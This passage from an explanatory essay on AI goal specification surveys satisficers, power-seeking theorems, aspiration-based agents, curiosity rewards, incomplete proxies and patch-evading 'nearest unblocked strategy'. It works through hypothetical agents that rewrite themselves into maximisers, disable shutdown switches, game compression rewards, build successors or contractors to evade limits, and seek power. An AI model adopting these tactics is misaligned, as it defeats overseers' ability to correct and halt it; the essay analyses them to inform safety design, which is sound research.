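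Staying a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

Becoming a maximiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only becoming a maximiser reaches nine, so she rewrites herself.

The result holds even if Sally sometimes turns down the first good offer. If she turned down the nine clips with probability r, she would expect 8.5 + r/2 clips, which reaches 9 only if r is 1. But the result requires her threshold to be the most that anyone could expect from the game. With a threshold of 8.7, she would only need to turn down the nine clips with probability 0.4, and with 8.5 she wouldn't need to change at all. Satisficing becomes maximising when the threshold is at the limit of what is possible, and designers can avoid this by setting it lower, as long as they know roughly where the limit is.

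Another commenter asked why Sally needs to rewrite anything. If she chooses a whole strategy before the toss, the strategy "if I win, turn down the nine" is worth nine clips and meets her threshold. This did little to reassure Armstrong, because a satisficer that chooses strategies this way already behaves like a maximiser. But that is true only when a single strategy meets the threshold, since an agent with several to choose from can still use its original rule for choosing among them.

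### Whether the agent needs to change

A satisficer already above its threshold has no need to become a maximiser, as several commenters objected. If a machine is running and the agent expects 9.5 clips from it, carrying on is acceptable. But an agent that has just received a task will usually be below its threshold, since doing nothing produces no clips. Even above the threshold, it has no reason to refuse the change. As one reply put it, a satisficer isn't motivated to continue to satisfice, only to take an action that satisfices now, and becoming a maximiser is such an action.

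One possible fix is to require that the agent's expected score never fall below the threshold in future. A participant who had tried to design this kind of "continuously satisficing agent" couldn't get it to work. Once above the threshold, the agent would blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

One commenter objected instead to the definition, arguing that if an agent is content with nine clips, its utility function should include that contentment. The commenter proposed a score of 1 if the expected number of clips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this score would refuse to become a clip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot that range. Armstrong replied that a bounded utility maximiser is already a maximiser, and that the remaining disagreement was about words.

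Capping the score matters in Sally's case, because a capped maximiser in her place would count ten clips as nine, expect 8.5 either way, and so gain nothing from the rewrite. The upper limit in the commenter's proposal matters even more, because a band from 8 to 11 excludes the plan that uses up the county's steel, which a minimum of nine would allow. The band still allows the lottery, whose expected value is ten.

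A threshold also leaves open which of the acceptable plans the agent will adopt. A maximiser rarely has several plans tied for the highest score, but a satisficer with a low threshold may have millions of acceptable plans. The rule for choosing among them therefore determines how safe the agent is.

Suppose a thousand plans pass the threshold and only ten of them are harmless. If the agent takes the plan with the highest score, it is a maximiser again. If it picks one at random, it has a 99% chance of choosing a harmful plan. If it takes the plan with the fewest steps, it may choose the rewrite. Simon's rule is to take the first acceptable plan, so its safety depends on the order of search. It works well if the program starts with what human managers usually do, and badly if it starts with the shortest computer programs. The threshold adds little safety because it removes only plans that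 make too few clips, and the plans people worry about make too many.

### Approving of a rule, and approving only of that rule

Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it would approve of keeping it. It is reflectively stable if the agent would also reject replacing it with a different kind of rule. A satisficer would accept a plan to build another satisficer, but it may just as readily accept a plan to build a maximiser.

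Suppose a satisficer with a threshold of nine clips expects 12 if it keeps its rule and 500 if it becomes a maximiser. Both options meet the threshold, so it could choose either. A maximiser considering the opposite change would compare 12 with 500 and refuse. Rewrites therefore tend to turn satisficers into maximisers, not the reverse. If each rewrite has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a maximiser, the chance that the agent is still a satisficer is about 36% after 20 rewrites and 0.6% after 100.

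A satisficer can start maximising without rewriting itself completely. According to Arbital, at many steps in an agent's reasoning, taking the highest-ranking solution would be just as easy as taking a random high-ranking one. An agent can also add optimisation to its surroundings by building something as simple as a thermostat, which forces part of the world to a particular temperature. Arbital concludes that a seemingly mild satisficer is sure to stay mild only if all its reasoning runs on fixed, known algorithms that never maximise, and if it builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. A designer could instead require every successor to be equally mild, but would then need a measure of mildness that works for thermostats, programs and hired contractors.

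### Satisficers and power

A satisficer may also seek power without changing its rule. The earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues covered only agents that choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to a much wider range of agents. The extension relies on retargetability, which means that changing one of an agent's settings, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

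They explain the idea with a version of the video game Pac-Man that has three outcomes. Either a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, or he survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximiser goes to the ghost in the two assignments where death is worth 10, and to a fruit in the other four. Each assignment that favours death has two counterparts that favour survival, made by swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's.

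Now suppose Pac-Man is a satisficer that picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3. In four of the six orders, death is worth 10 or 5, so he picks between death and one fruit and survives half the time. In the other two, death is worth 0, so he picks between the two fruits and always survives. Averaged over the six orders, he survives two-thirds of the time, the same as the maximiser. Raising or lowering the threshold would not change this average, because two of the three outcomes require him to be alive. If staying alive gave him 999 outcomes instead of two, he would survive 99.9% of the time on average.

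Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for agents that minimise utility, for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. The theorem would not apply to an agent that went to the ghost whatever its settings, but nobody could direct that agent to do anything else. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will also be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward based on the items it collects can direct it to another room. The newer Go-Explore explores much better, and they expect it to be much more retargetable.

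How much this tells us about a particular satisficer depends on what "most" means. Here it refers to the variants of a utility function made by shuffling its values among the outcomes, with each variant counted equally. The theorem applies only if enough of these variants are possible goals for the agent. But designers do not choose goals by shuffling. The goal of making nine paperclips gives similar values to similar outcomes, whereas a typical shuffled version might give a high value to nine clips in a red box and a very low value to nine in a blue one. The theorem is therefore more worrying if training produces goals that nobody can predict than if a designer wrote the goal.

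Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world. They also say they use "reward function" loosely, since training an agent with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that reward in new situations.

If the goal is known, we can calculate whether a satisficer would resist shutdown. Suppose its machine has a 0.95 chance of making ten clips, so E[N] is 9.5, and the operators switch it off first with probability p. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it expects 9.5 × (1 − p) clips, which meets its threshold of nine as long as p is no more than about 0.05. Within that margin, the satisficer can leave the switch alone, though it could also disable it. If p is 0.2, leaving the switch alone gives only 7.6 expected clips, so the agent has to disable the switch or find a plan that makes enough extra clips to compensate.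 A maximiser has no such margin, because any chance of shutdown lowers the number of clips it expects. To give the satisficer a wide margin, the designer has to set the threshold well below what the agent can easily achieve.

The main published criticism is Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2026). It discusses Turner and Tadepalli's result but concentrates on the original model by Turner and colleagues, and Thorstad expects many of his remarks to apply to the theorems that extend it. He objects that pursuing some power is not the same as pursuing enough to disempower humanity, and removing the assumption of optimality doesn't answer that objection. Counting the outcomes Pac-Man can reach by staying alive doesn't show how much harm an agent would do to others to reach them.

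Thorstad describes two kinds of misaligned agent that might do such harm. One counts human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. The other values some goal so highly that a feasible amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowerment, which he calls "rapid swamping". He argues that no existing example of a badly generalised goal, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open, is nearly misaligned enough.

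If a satisficer's score has no cap, a large gain can swamp a harm. Suppose a takeover yields a billion clips and its harm counts as a loss of 1,000. The total is far above the threshold of nine, so the satisficer may accept the takeover. If the designer caps the value of the clips at nine before subtracting the harm, the same plan scores −991 and fails. Combining a cap with a threshold therefore protects here, but only against harms the designer has included in the score.

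### Aspirations with an upper limit

Since a minimum alone admits extreme plans, a natural repair is to add a maximum. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam research institute PIK, and Clément Dumas described a learning version of this idea in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, a LessWrong post dated October 2023. Heitzig also co-wrote *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which develops an algorithm for agents that plan with a known model of the world.

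The designer chooses one or more quantities to measure and sets an aspiration, meaning a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. The agent doesn't try to maximise any of these quantities. One of the paper's examples is buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. If o, a and c are the numbers of oranges, apples and euros, the aspiration is

o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10

The agent would accept ten apples for nine euros, or six oranges and four apples for eight euros. It has no reason to prefer the cheaper basket, because both are good enough.

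In the simplest case, the agent has a target for a single quantity, such as making nine clips in expectation. It first works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals possible after each action. It then picks a candidate action by whatever rule the designer likes. If nine is within that action's range, the agent takes the action and keeps nine as its target.

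If nine is outside an action's range, the agent aims for the nearest value in that range and pairs the action with one whose range is on the other side of nine. For example, bending wire by hand can produce 0 to 6 clips, and using a machine can produce 12 to 100. The agent aims for 6 clips if it works by hand and for 12, rather than 100, if it uses the machine. It chooses between the two with equal probability, so the expected number of clips is ½ × 6 + ½ × 12 = 9.

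After acting, the agent has to adjust its aim to what has happened. Suppose a different machine has an even chance of running well, and producing 0 to 30 clips, or running badly, and producing 0 to 10. Before the agent knows which, the expected range is 0 to 20, and an aim of nine is 45% of the way up. The agent then aims 45% of the way up whichever range it gets, which is 13.5 clips if the machine runs well and 4.5 if it runs badly, so the average is still nine. It keeps acting and adjusting its aim until the task ends. If the aspiration is an interval rather than a number, the agent shifts the interval in the same way and shrinks it where it doesn't fit.

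Dima and colleagues prove that this method fulfils any achievable aspiration, provided that the task has finitely many states, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and its model of the world is correct. Preparation time grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions between states. One part of the calculation, the search for a suitable set of reference plans, has no proven time limit, but experiments on random artificial tasks suggest that it is fast. Neither the proofs nor the experiments show whether the agent avoids harm in a realistic environment.

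A designer can also use the algorithm to build a satisficer, by setting the upper limit at the highest possible total. But because the agent shrinks its aspirations as it goes, its later upper limits may be below the maximum. Dima and colleagues point out that such an agent avoids maximisation in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

The agent still needs a way to choose among acceptable actions, and the paper suggests several safety criteria. The agent could prefer actions similar to those of a default policy learned from humans, or avoid states from which it could make the world very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues advise against always taking the action that does best on these criteria, because they want to avoid the unintended consequences of optimisation. They recommend choosing at random, with a higher probability for actions that do better.

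An aspiration for an expected total restricts only the average. The lottery with a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 clips has an expected total of ten, so it satisfies an aspiration of 8 to 11. The method also lets designers set aspirations for probabilities, which can exclude the lottery. They might require at least a 0.95 chance of nine clips and at most a one-in-a-million chance of a fire, and the lottery would fail the first condition.

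The design is harder to make safe against small changes to the agent and against successors. In the single-quantity case, the agent has to work out a maximising plan to know the top of its range, so a small change to the program could make it carry out that plan. An upper limit on clips excludes hiring a contractor who is certain to make a billion of them. Unless the designer also limits instruments, the agent could still hire a contractor who makes exactly nine clips and then fills the county with instruments for counting them.

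## Adding an aesthetic sense or another second preference

A clip-maker would sacrifice everything else in the county because it values only paperclips. An obvious fix is to give it other preferences. A person told to make paperclips would tire of them long before the steel ran out, and an agent that also cared about beauty, novelty or variety might likewise find a galaxy of identical clips tedious. Its goals would also compete for the same steel, land and electricity, so perhaps no single goal could take everything.

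A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) makes a good case for this hope. They object that paperclips are a kind of anti-art, so using them as the example makes unfamiliar values look worthless. People can admire a stamp collection or a death-metal record without sharing the taste, and the commenter expects to find something to admire in an AI's creations too, because "novelty seems rather intrinsic to agency". On this view, a machine that maximises music is easier to live with and more likely to exist than one that maximises paperclips.

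That may be a fair guess about minds that develop somewhat as ours do. But an agent that ranks plans by the number of clips gains nothing from novelty unless novelty leads to more clips. A designer would have to decide what counts as novel and then add a taste for it.

### What an aesthetic sense would measure

Yudkowsky discussed whether intelligence automatically brings boredom with it in *In Praise of Boredom*, a 2009 LessWrong essay. Any competent agent explores, because it can't know which option is best until it has tried a few. But exploring to find the best option is different from wanting variety for its own sake. Suppose a clip-maker will run for 10,000 days and has ten untested designs for a wire-bending machine, each of which takes a day to test. It tests them all, because ten days of tests could raise its output for the other 9,990, and then runs the best machine for the rest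 of the time. A person would soon be bored, but the agent has nothing left to learn that would be worth a day's production.

One reply is that boredom approximates the best way of exploring, so a cleverer agent would have a better version of it. The universe may also be too complicated for anyone to finish exploring, in which case a clip-maker would always have interesting problems to solve. This could be true for a long time. But where people have found perfect play, as in chess endgames with few pieces, it tends to consist of baffling moves that a computer repeats whenever the position recurs. And however interesting the clip-maker's problems are, it would work on them only to make clips, and would have no reason to leave anyone else alive to enjoy the solutions.

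The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a formula for taste that a machine could actually use. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he suggests that an observer finds something beautiful if it can describe it briefly, given what it already knows, and finds it interesting while it is still learning to describe it more briefly. The reward for curiosity is the saving:

Reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

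Suppose the agent photographs its first thousand paperclips and stores each picture in 8,000 bits, or 8 million bits in all. It then learns that every picture shows the same clip from a different angle, so it needs only 8,000 bits for the clip and ten for each angle, or 18,000 in all. Its reward is the 7,982,000 bits it saves. The next thousand clips earn it nothing because it already stores each picture in ten bits, so by this measure the agent does get bored with paperclips. Pure noise earns nothing either, since learning can't shorten its description.

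Yudkowsky objects that the agent could earn the reward much more easily than through art or science. It could build a box that encrypts a million zeros with a secret 256-bit key. The output looks like noise and takes a million bits to store. Once the box reveals the key, the agent can describe the whole stream in a few hundred bits, nearly a million fewer. It can then repeat this with new keys for as long as it has electricity.

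The formula also gives the agent no reason to protect anything it has finished learning about. Once the agent has a good description of the valley, it gets no further reward from studying the valley and can build there. Schmidhuber proposed the formula to explain curiosity, art and science, and to make machines learn. It may serve those purposes well without preserving what people find beautiful.

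Simpler measures of variety are even easier to satisfy. If the score counts only clips that differ from one another, the agent can engrave a different serial number on each one. Forty digits can distinguish 10^40 clips, which at a gram each would weigh about five million times as much as the Sun.

A designer could instead train a model of human taste on people's ratings. This avoids writing a formula, but people rate some things highly only because they lead to others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a little reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else. In its main example, the agent can earn a twentieth of the final goal's reward at every step by staying at the instrumental goal. Reaching the final goal earns the full reward but is followed by a very long spell in an ordinary state, which makes the average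 reward lower, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal. Similarly, a taste model that gave some reward for concert halls as well as concerts could lead an agent to build halls in which nobody ever plays.

### Dividing resources between clips and beauty

Even if a designer solved this problem and could measure beauty perfectly, the amount of beauty the agent produces would still depend on how its score combines beauty with clips. In the earlier choice between two factory plans, an agent that gave beauty a weight of one million would spare the valley from the second factory, but not from a larger one expected to add 1.1 million clips.

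The same thing happens when the agent can divide its resources as it likes. Let R be its total resources, x the amount it uses for clips and y the amount it uses for beauty, so that x + y = R. The table shows how much the agent uses for beauty under five rules.

| What the agent maximises | Beauty if R is 1,000 | Beauty if R is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0.9y | 0 | 0 |
| x + 1.1y | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
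| x + 100 ln(1 + y) | 99 | 99 |
| 70 ln x + 30 ln y | 300 | 300,000 |
| x, with y at least 200 | 200 | 200 |

In the first two rows, both goals are linear and compete for resources, so whichever goal gains more from the first unit also gains more from the last and receives all the resources. A small change in the weight can move everything from one goal to the other.

The third rule gives beauty diminishing returns. The next unit of beauty adds about 100 ÷ (1 + y) to the score, where y is the number of units already put into beauty, while the next unit of clips always adds 1. The two are equal when y is 99, so the agent puts 99 units into beauty and the rest into clips. That is almost a tenth of the total if the agent has a thousand units, but only about a hundredth of one per cent if it has a million. An agent with this rule might look well balanced in a small test and then put nearly everything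 into clips once it has far more resources.

A designer could reverse the curves, so that clips have diminishing returns and beauty does not. The agent would then make 99 units of clips and use all its remaining resources to make beauty. This only makes beauty the unbounded objective, and any flaw in the designer's measure of beauty would matter as much as the number of clips did before.

With two logarithms, the shares stay at 70% and 30% however many resources the agent gains. This is the best of the five rules for anyone who cares about both goals, because the agent never gives up either entirely. A minimum quota is easier to write, but it leaves the remainder to clips and gives the agent a reason to fill the quota with whatever counts as beauty and takes the fewest resources.

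Under all five rules, the agent uses up all of R. Suppose some of the resources are farmland, which the designer forgot to mention, and let z be the amount the agent leaves as farmland, so that x + y + z = R. As long as z is above zero, the agent can take a unit from it, give it to clips or beauty and get a higher score, so z ends at zero under every rule. The designer could add a quota for farmland, but that wouldn't protect anything else the designer forgot to mention.

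### What happens to whatever the designer leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of the farmland result. In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but a constraint makes it impossible to have more of everything at once. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising the proxy until it is as high as possible.

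The paper's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends at the lowest level it can reach. If one of them were higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy does mention.

The lowest possible level is not always a disaster, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out. Their second theorem gives the condition under which it is. Suppose the possible states with at least a given utility always form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Then, for every incomplete proxy and any level of human utility, however low, the robot will eventually push utility to that level or below if the lower limit on even one unmentioned attribute is low enough. Diminishing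 returns, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee that the condition holds. If it fails, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while human utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Their main example is a content recommendation system. The human cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. Because well-being and diversity are hard to measure, the designers have the system maximise only revenue plus engagement.

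Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below zero. If the system treats the two members of each pair alike, it goes through the following stages.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
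| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and human utility rise together, because revenue and engagement were being neglected. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while utility falls below where it started. Designers who tested the system only up to the midpoint would have seen only improvement. In this version the loss is modest because the numbers stop at zero. The theorem's unlimited losses require something that can get much worse, such as farmland if losing it means famine.

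Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider three remedies. First, the robot could keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Impact penalties try to do this, but they have the difficulties described earlier. In the example, this remedy would be safe but useless, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units, which leaves the robot no room to improve anything else.

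The second remedy is for the human to change the proxy as the world changes. The designers were right to ask for revenue and engagement at the start, when increasing either reduced diversity very little. At the midpoint this is no longer true, and if they stop the system there, they keep a utility of 20. To guarantee improvement, the robot must change the world slowly compared with how fast people react and must not waste resources. If it could destroy much of the diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. It must also let the human change the proxy, which an ordinary maximiser has a reason to prevent.

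Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee, that the world converges on the best outcome for the human. At each step, the human names the attributes that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and the robot holds the others fixed. In the example, the robot might first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. It could then do the same with well-being and engagement and reach 20. But to choose the pairs, the designers must know how much well-being matters at each step, and they left it out of the proxy because they couldn't measure it.

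The philosopher Sven Neth has objected that the model considers only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy could include everything people care about and still be simpler than human values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the result to such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume training guarantees that the agent wants more of every attribute people want more of. The agent can still trade one attribute for another at the wrong rate.

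In their simplest illustration, people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b. If a + b cannot exceed 100, people would choose 100 units of a, worth 200 to them, but the agent chooses 100 units of b, worth only 100 to people. In a second example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. In general, they show that the worst proxy of this kind can lead to the outcome people like least among those where no attribute can increase without another falling.

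A designer who writes the score can use the two-logarithm rule to prevent the restaurant agent from giving up satisfaction entirely. Cross and colleagues consider a designer who knows only that a trained agent wants more of both. This designer knows less, but may be closer to the situation that training can offer.

They also show that high agreement with people is not enough. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. It agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. This agent would pass a test that allows disagreement about a quarter of the settings, and if it maximised value it would then choose the crash. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and one such disagreement among them would be enough to cause a crash.

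These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe one of their constructions as not particularly natural. If training favours simple scores, scores with a strange exception for one crash might be rare. But their informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, notes that changing the programming language used to measure simplicity could make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

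The exception in the same account is a proxy that is close to human values in every possible state, which does rule out the worst outcomes. Suppose the two never differ by more than 0.01. At worst, the proxy overrates the state the agent chooses by 0.01 and underrates the best state by 0.01, so people lose at most 0.02 compared with the best state. Overoptimisation therefore requires a large error in some state, which is hard to rule out because nobody can check every state.

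Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a related argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They argue that, for a sufficiently capable agent in a complex environment, designers would have to supply an impractical amount of information about human preferences to make such an objective safe. They measure this information in bits. A message of k bits, whether code or a record of people's choices, can pick out at most 2^k different objectives.

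Marklund and colleagues' conclusion assumes that expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal is much worse than acting with no knowledge. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. The assumption is plausible for a very capable agent but not for a weak one, and they find that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and gives valuable results. Adding a term for beauty would only slightly lengthen the message that specifies the objective.

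A second preference could also concern conduct instead of outcomes. In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an AI could care enough about outcomes to invent technology and still have a stable preference for following norms, and he gives humans as an example. He also warns that an agent without that preference might outcompete one that had it. Another commenter doubts that a preference for respecting people's boundaries would hold, because a rule that works by blocking actions gives the agent a reason to look for actions it doesn't block.

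### One forbidden plan and two patches

Most of these failures have the same cause, which Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes. The plan with the highest score tends to lie at the edge of what is possible, where it may no longer resemble what the designer had in mind. Stuart Russell explains that an agent maximising some variables tends to push the others to extreme values. In the smile example, the designer specified the number of smiles but not the size of the faces, so the system makes tiny ones. If it has a tonne of material and each face weighs m grams, it can make 1,000,000 ÷ m faces, and therefore makes m as small as possible.

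A maximiser reliably picks a strange object that counts as a smile, because the strange ones score highest. This differs from ordinary ambiguity, where an agent choosing at random among the objects that count as smiles might well pick a normal one. The same thing happens with worthy goals. An agent that maximised human safety would reduce human freedom to zero, since almost everything people choose to do involves some risk.

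The usual response is to forbid the strange plan. Arbital gives the example of forbidding the enchanted broom to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The broom obeys, but uses its 50 kilograms to build a smaller agent, which builds others, and they flood the workshop.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the clearest example of repeated patches. It follows an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. When it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin. After becoming more capable again, it plans to use cocaine instead. Eventually the programmers extend the penalty to forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone.

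Suppose the plans have the scores in the second column of the table below. The next two columns show the scores after each patch. A star marks the highest score in each column.

| Plan | No patch | First patch: no heroin from the AI | Second patch: no drugs from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gives people heroin | 80* | −20 | −20 |
| The AI gives people cocaine | 78 | 78* | −22 |
| The AI pays people to give others heroin | 75 | 75 | 75* |
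| Jokes and help with the rubbish | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each patch lowers the scores of only the plans it names, so the programmers would have to block every plan that scores more than 5 before the AI went back to jokes. They nearly manage it in Arbital's story, after also blocking hired helpers and an advertising campaign for heroin. The AI then goes back to helping landladies, and everything seems fine. Once it is capable enough to prevent further edits, it notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

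A larger penalty wouldn't help, because subtracting a million points for heroin would still leave cocaine with a score of 78. A penalty for everything that might be a drug would block ordinary psychiatric treatment, which the programmers in the story have to exempt.

The problem arises only under three conditions. First, the agent must be searching for plans that meet some criterion, so that if one is blocked it finds another. Second, the setting must be too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbouring plans. In noughts and crosses, a designer could forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the designer must lack an exact definition of success. People can't list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because everyone agrees on what counts as checkmate. Arbital recommends permitting a limited set of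 plans known to be acceptable, instead of permitting everything and then forbidding the bad ones.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he didn't expect anyone to build a system that maximises a goal with ad hoc penalties for bad solutions, because that "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to maximise something at some point. Both thought the patches would fail, but they disagreed about whether designs without an explicit goal would need them.

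### Learning what the patches have in common

Programmers who write a dozen patches usually have a common aim in mind, and Armstrong suggests in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that the AI could learn it. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. The programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid it to break blue vases, and it breaks a red one. The robot could instead treat these rules as examples and conclude that it shouldn't break vases of any colour.

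Armstrong would like this to work across very different cases. For example, from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, the AI might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He leaves open whether any set of examples is rich enough for this. He also asks whether the AI might learn to manipulate the humans who write the patches.

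One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. "Don't break vases" is simpler than the same rule with an exception for mauve vases, so a network might well learn the general rule. Another pointed out that this helps only if the rule people want is the simplest one that fits. If people reward the AI by pressing a button, "make people press the button" may be simpler than anything they hoped to teach. A third objected that a child told off for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed. That is true, but the child already knows why people care about vases, and the robot would have to learn this from the patches.

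The comments also mention a real case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, a rule change blocked one of its strategies and it found a similar one. To avoid the same outcome, Armstrong's method would need to change how the agent evaluates the whole family of plans. If it only produces a broader prohibition, the agent will look for the most similar plan that is still allowed.

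### Many goals and many constraints

A better argument for a second preference is that it gives the agent another use for resources it would otherwise spend on excessive checking. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for completing its order of clips and 0.00001 for every unit of resources it turns into something beautiful. If it starts with the same doubt as in the earlier recounting example, and each recount uses one unit, it stops after two recounts. A third would raise its expected score by only 0.000009, less than the 0.00001 it gets by turning that unit into something beautiful.

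An aesthetic sense has an advantage over a penalty for effort because the designer doesn't have to list every resource. The agent has a reason not to waste on recounts anything it could use to create beauty. But this stops the over-verification only if the agent never has enough beauty. Otherwise, it eventually goes back to using spare resources for checking, and now it has two things to check. An agent that never has enough beauty will use up everything left over from making clips, so the designer has to get the measure of beauty right.

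Perhaps two goals are simply too few. Under *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a commenter suggested that an agent with several targets would be safer than an agent with one, because an extreme effort to meet one target could ruin its chances of meeting another. Armstrong replied that several targets reduce to one. If the agent needs more than N1 of the first good and N2 of the second, it can define a single score as the smaller of the two surpluses and require its expected value to be above zero:

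U3 = min(U1 − N1, U2 − N2)

This single target is stricter than the two separate ones. Suppose an agent needs more than nine clips and nine songs in expectation, and a coin toss will give it either twenty clips and no songs or twenty songs and no clips. It expects ten of each, so the toss meets both separate targets. But whichever way the coin lands, one surplus is −9, so the toss misses the single target. Armstrong's version therefore prevents the agent from gambling one good against the other. But the agent could still meet the target by becoming a maximiser of U3, which was his original objection to satisficers.

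The commenter accepted the reduction but argued that the number of goals still matters. The more things an agent looks after, the more likely it is that one of them is connected with something the designer forgot. Satisfying the list while neglecting everything else might therefore become much harder as the list grows, perhaps exponentially. People care about hundreds or thousands of things, and an agent that cared about a good fraction of them might be unable to neglect the rest.

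Suppose each listed goal has an independent 5% chance of depending on farmland. The chance that at least one goal depends on it is about 10% with two goals, 92% with fifty, and over 99% with a hundred. This is a serious objection to the farmland example, where clips and beauty had no use for crops. If the agent also had to keep people healthy and restaurants open, farmland would probably survive.

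The argument holds only if the connections last, however. Happiness and smiles are closely connected in ordinary life, but an agent that can manufacture tiny faces can produce smiles without happiness. Farmland is connected with health until the agent finds a way to feed people that uses fewer resources. An agent that is short of resources has a reason to look for such substitutes, and a more capable agent will find more of them. Having many goals therefore offers good protection against an agent that works roughly as people do, but less against one that can replace whatever its goals depend on. The protection is complete only if the list of goals is complete, which Arbital calls full coverage.

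Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, makes a more radical version of the argument. He thinks stories about perverse instructions assume the wrong kind of machine, one that follows a few strict rules to their logical conclusion. In the systems he favours, a concept such as friendliness consists of a very large number of weak constraints, each connected to many others, and the system settles on whatever satisfies most of them at once. Nobody has to write a rule against psychological manipulation, because manipulation involves deception, deception is connected to harm, and both conflict with much of what the system has learned about being friendly.

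In such a system, one mistake does little damage. Suppose a hundred constraints bear on a plan, each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and a bad plan passes only if at least half are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least half are wrong is less than one in 10^20. But if the constraints come from the same data and reflect the same misunderstanding, the chance that they are all wrong together could be as high as one in ten. Loosemore expects the errors to be largely independent, while his critics think they may be strongly correlated.

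Weak constraints must also shape the search for plans. If a separate maximiser proposes plans and the constraints only approve or reject them, the maximiser will look for plans that the constraints wrongly approve, just as the happiness machine looked for drugs that weren't on the list. Loosemore wants a system with no central maximiser. He accepts that it would have no mathematical guarantee, but argues that it could still be more reliable in practice than a system that has such a guarantee.

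Designers could test this by repeatedly putting a system into unfamiliar situations and checking whether its concepts still match people's. If they do, that would be good evidence that the constraints don't all fail together. The evidence would be weaker for situations where the system has options it didn't have during the tests, and an agent keeps gaining new options as it becomes more capable.

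## Counters, deadlines and agents willing to stop

If no goal is safe to pursue forever, a designer might settle for an agent that doesn't run forever. The designer could halt the agent after a fixed number of steps, or make its objective count only the paperclips that exist by a certain date. Only the date limit changes what the agent gains by preparing for the time after it stops.

### A counter on the machine and a date in the goal

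Suppose an agent makes ten clips a step, and a counter halts it after 1,000 steps. If it makes clips the whole time, it makes 10,000. It could instead spend 900 steps building an automatic factory and the other 100 making clips. It would then make only 1,000 clips itself, but the factory would make 10 million after the agent had stopped.

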